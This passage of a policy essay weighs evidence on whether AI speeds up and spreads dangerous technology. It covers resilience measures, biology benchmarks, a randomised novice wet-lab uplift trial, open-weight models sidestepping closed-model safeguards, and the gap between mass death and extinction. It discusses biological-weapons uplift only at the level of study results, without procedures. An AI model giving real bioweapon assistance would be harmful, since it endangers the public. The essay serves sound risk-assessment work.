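AI Impacts' remaining objection is that many technologies accelerate technological progress, and it isn't clear that AI is worse than the others. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, collects several historical cases that offer some support. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed was much narrower. The American government also tried to restrict encryption software, fearing it would help criminals. Courts and officials later rolled the restrictions back, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

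Their closest parallel to AI is software that searches automatically for security flaws. For years, such programs have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anybody can download them for free. Defenders had the same programs as attackers, and deeper access to the systems they were testing. The programs became a standard part of computer defence.

The objection doesn't establish that AI is tolerable. If AI is no worse than other technologies that speed up progress, they could all be dangerous. Somebody who accepts the vulnerable world hypothesis will say that they are, and that humanity has avoided disaster so far by luck. To reassure this person, one would have to show that more than luck was involved.

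There are also two good reasons to think AI is different. First, it may be general enough to speed up work in biology, chemistry, computing and weapons engineering during the same few years. Encryption and flaw-finding software each changed one field, and people in that field had time to adjust. Second, the journalist Derek Thompson, to whom Kapoor and Narayanan were replying, says that some of AI's risks are emergent and unknown even to its developers, which would make it hard to know where to prepare.

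The other reason comes from the unpopular projects version of the argument, in which AI could replace workers who might refuse to take part. Someone who found bomb-making instructions online in 1995 still had to do the work or find helpers. Machines have often replaced workers, but not usually the chemist, the engineer and the planner at once. If AI can do that, comparing it with the internet understates the change.

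### Resilience

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is unusual. They call it transformative, and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available, so they doubt that society can rely on aligning the models or keeping them out of the wrong hands. They favour many kinds of defence, and want resilience, which they consider the most neglected, to become central. Resilience is a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

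In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan explain why they expect so little from restricting access. Controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, because the techniques are well known and publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. Effective restrictions would have to cover downloadable models and even paid access to capable ones, and governments might need to do the same for the next powerful technology.

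Resilience measures target the steps an attacker must still take after getting help from AI. Someone planning a biological attack needs materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how as well as advice. Governments could require better screening of orders for synthetic biology, track access to dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to look for gaps in these controls. These measures would help whether or not an attacker had used AI. They also bear directly on whether defences fail, a step that the tools argument leaves out.

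One problem is paying for these measures. Their benefits are widely shared, so no single company or agency has much reason to provide them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions British government grants totalling up to £4 million for protecting societal systems, compared with $33.9 billion of private investment in generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but resilience is only one of the causes it will support. There is also little evidence so far on how well most of the measures work against AI risks. Kapoor and Narayanan say resilience needs legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies, and they don't think the American government is good at these things.

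Policymakers don't have to choose strictly between resilience and restriction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* recommends both, and warns that resilience "should not excuse preventable upstream risks". Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare. A few months would help if defenders used them.

A harder problem for the resilience position is that societies usually become resilient by suffering harm and learning from it. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the early internet upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time, when 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. People then repaired the damage and wrote better software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides resilience into resisting a shock, absorbing it, recovering from it and adapting afterwards, and both recovery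 and adaptation require survivors. Most weapons, even some terrible ones, would leave survivors, but if a tool could kill everyone, only defences built before its first use would help.

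## What the evidence shows about access, speed and extinction

### Access: written tests

Most of the evidence on access comes from biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is much less reassuring than the 2024 interim report. It finds that AI systems now match or beat experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons. OpenAI's o3 model, for example, outperformed 94 per cent of experts on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. On one such test, the leading model scored 43.8 per cent, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1 per cent (*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, 2026).

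AI also helps beginners with written work. The same review cites a 2026 study of eight sets of biology tasks done on a computer, in which novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet.

AI companies have acted on such results without being sure what they mean. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models, and OpenAI took similar steps with GPT-5 Thinking and ChatGPT Agent. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered an early warning under the company's safety rules. Anthropic and OpenAI said they lacked definitive evidence of danger and were taking precautions because they couldn't rule it out. A company can reasonably take such precautions long before anyone has shown that its model would enable a beginner to make a weapon.

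Amodei, one of the few people to have put a number on the effect, wrote in his 2026 essay that by mid-2025 models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in relevant areas. Such an increase is much more alarming if the original chance of success was one in four than if it was one in a thousand.

### Access: a trial in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of whether this help carries over to laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. Participants worked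 alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks, which were harmless stand-ins for the work of producing a virus. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

This result is no evidence of uplift, but it isn't strong evidence against it either, because hardly anyone in either group finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

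The other measures slightly favour AI. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks. The difference was clearest in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, but it fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So the trial is compatible with both Amodei's doubling and no effect, but it makes a tripling unlikely, at least for tasks like these.

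Most specialists had expected more of the AI group to succeed. In a companion survey, experts and skilled forecasters predicted that 27 per cent would complete the core tasks. One of the people who ran the trial writes in a post for METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat because of the result.

### Why good test scores may not carry over

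Experts write the questions in most biology tests for AI, using technical terms and including the relevant details. A beginner in a laboratory may not know which details matter, what to ask next or when an answer is wrong. Making the tests even slightly more realistic makes them harder for AI. *LABBench2* (2026), a revised set of biology research tasks, requires models to write their own answers and often to find the information in files or by searching. Accuracy was between 26 and 46 per cent lower than on the earlier version, depending on the model.

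Some laboratory skills are also hard to put into words, such as keeping samples sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Both groups in the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show these things. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

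Using AI more would probably not have changed the result by itself, since participants who used it more heavily did no better at growing cells. The participants may still have used AI badly, as 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model.

Bad advice from the models may have mattered more. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the AI group's transcripts and notebooks for one task. Participants first had to choose the right materials from a list, which takes no manual skill. Only 29 people ended up with materials and a method that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) completed the task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having requested the right materials, which made clumsiness at the bench seem to be the main problem, but many of the 56 had requested several materials and then used the wrong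 ones.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes behind this. If all 60 people who requested materials had received good advice, and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly despite poor advice were presumably more able than the rest, and it covers only one task. But it suggests that a repeat of the trial with current models would find a larger effect.

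Other evidence points to progress since 2025, though not on every task. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many test questions are no longer very informative about new models, and that recent gains are mostly in the difficult tasks thought most relevant to real risks. EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found that models had become better at answering biology questions but still struggled to complete a DNA design task from start to finish.

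Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, think inexperience provides little protection. They distinguish routine laboratory skills, which people can learn in weeks or months, from expert judgement, which takes years, and argue that the simplest kinds of misuse need only the routine skills. American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022 alone, so many people already have these skills. The trial partly supports Jia and colleagues, since more than half of the people with only the internet grew cells, far more than the researchers had expected. But fewer than 7 per cent of this internet-only group completed all three core tasks in eight weeks, which suggests that skills can be hard to combine even if each is easy to learn.

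### From uplift to harm

Uplift in the laboratory would raise the risk of an attack less than proportionally. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. A less than proportional increase seems sensible, because an attacker also has to obtain equipment and regulated materials. Active Site provided a fully equipped laboratory, so its trial did not test those steps.

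Novices may also be the wrong people to study. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some university training in biology could gain more from AI than complete beginners do, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The physician Céline Gounder (2026) writes in *Anthropic report* that Anthropic disclosed five cases in September 2026 in which people had used Claude for risky biological research, and that all of the users were scientists. Trials with experts would be much harder to run than the Active Site trial, partly because success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure.

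Anthropic could block those five cases because Claude runs on computers that Anthropic controls or supervises. Nobody can do the same for an open-weight model that someone has downloaded. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) that such models trail the best closed ones by six to seven months in cybersecurity. If the gap in biology is similar, people could get the help that a closed model's safeguards block from an open-weight model about half a year later. The Active Site trial began in June 2025, and its results came out nearly eight months later, in February 2026. At that pace, a model as capable as the ones in a trial could be free to download before the results were published.

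Many specialised tools for biology are already openly available. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 AI tools for biology in which only 3 per cent had any safeguards. These tools mostly require more expertise to use than a chatbot, but developers are increasingly adding chat interfaces to them.

### Speed and labour

The most impressive evidence that AI can speed up discovery comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) that OpenAI withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model therefore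 solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. AI Impacts fears a sudden burst of discoveries like this, though mathematical discoveries can't hurt anyone directly.

Programming provides better evidence on labour. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how he moved the Bun software project, about 535,000 lines of code, from one programming language to another in 11 days. Anthropic's Claude did the work under one engineer's supervision. This clearly supports the unpopular projects version's premise that AI will let a few people carry out large projects. Even if most programmers had refused to work on this one, their refusal would have done little to stop it.

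But both achievements depended on being able to check results quickly and easily. A mathematical proof needs no laboratory, and a computer can often verify it. In Sumner's case, the old program already showed what the new one had to do. A biologist, by contrast, may have to wait days for cells to grow, only to find that the experiment has failed for no obvious reason. As a small example of the difference, people with AI in the Active Site trial made their first request for materials in the DNA assembly task sooner than people without it, but they were no more likely to request the right ones.

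A standard formula shows how much the slow steps matter. If AI speeds up a fraction *p* of a project by a factor *s* and leaves the rest alone, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If half of a project is thinking and half is physical work, making the thinking ten times faster speeds up the whole project only about 1.8 times. Even instant thinking would only double the project's speed. For a project done entirely on a computer, *p* can be close to one, and the overall speed-up is then close to *s*.

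The formula is too pessimistic if better thinking also reduces the number of experiments needed. Bengio and colleagues note that AI-designed proteins often fail, but testing them is still much faster than designing proteins by hand. They also describe researchers using an AI model to generate a significantly modified virus from scratch, the first AI design of a whole genome. The virus infects bacteria, not people. AI is therefore already speeding up some biological discovery, but neither example comes close to hundreds of results in one day.

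AI is also beginning to do some of the laboratory work. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran the programs that controlled a robot and other instruments. The researchers still designed the experiments, operated the bench and judged the results. OpenAI has tested whether AI can improve a standard laboratory reaction. The reaction suited the test because it has controlled components, unlike living cells, and a clear measure of success. Those features also make it unusually like a problem on a computer, so success there would not show that AI can manage a long project with many uncertain steps.

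Computer attacks are the main exception, since they involve no physical experiments. The evidence from programming applies to them almost directly. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers, including some linked to governments, are already using AI.

### Mass death and extinction

Even if AI greatly speeds up and spreads dangerous technologies, they may not be able to end humanity. Grace and Young list the objection that technologies catastrophic enough to threaten extinction "may not be feasible soon, even with relatively advanced AI". On LessWrong, where their post also appeared, a commenter called this objection "bad criticism that no one would really stand by". The commenter pointed out that AI can already make predictions about proteins, and thought the idea that AI won't have applications in biological weapons was very easy to dismiss.

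This misses the point of the objection. Someone could expect AI to help with biological weapons that kill millions of people and still doubt that any of them would kill everyone. One reader of the AI Impacts blog similarly doubts that any of the ten risks on the list is existential, but thinks that each could cause harm, "maybe all at once".

The difference between mass death and extinction is larger than it may sound. A disaster that killed 99 per cent of the world's eight billion people would leave 80 million alive, about the population of Germany. One that killed 99.99 per cent would leave 800,000. The last survivors would also tend to be the hardest to reach, since they would include people in remote places and those who had had time to isolate themselves. A collapse from which the survivors never recovered might still count as existential on AI Impacts' definition, but the tools page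 gives no reason to expect a permanent collapse.

The uplift trials provide almost no evidence about extinction. They test whether beginners can do laboratory work that experts already know how to do, and humanity has so far survived the diseases those experts know. A tool that could kill everyone would probably have to be new. A deliberate release of a known disease could still be much worse than a natural outbreak, and the prospect of millions of deaths would be reason enough to prevent one.

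The most serious candidate is mirror life, an organism that Amodei fears could destroy all other life. Its molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary living things. Since it would spread by itself, nobody would have to track down the last survivors. It is a good reply to the claim that no such tool is possible, but a weaker one to the claim that none is feasible soon, because the scientists who warned about it in 2024 thought it was one to a few decades away. If AI only doubled the speed of the work, that would become roughly five to fifteen years.

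Only highly trained researchers could currently create mirror life, so evidence about undergraduates with chatbots is barely relevant to it. Whether AI can help these researchers do original science, or do it without them, matters more. Many of them have given up work on mirror life, so anyone who wanted to continue might struggle to find skilled colleagues. In the unpopular projects version of the argument, AI would remove this obstacle. AI has largely removed it for programming, but in *LabApprentice* people still had to do the lab work by hand.
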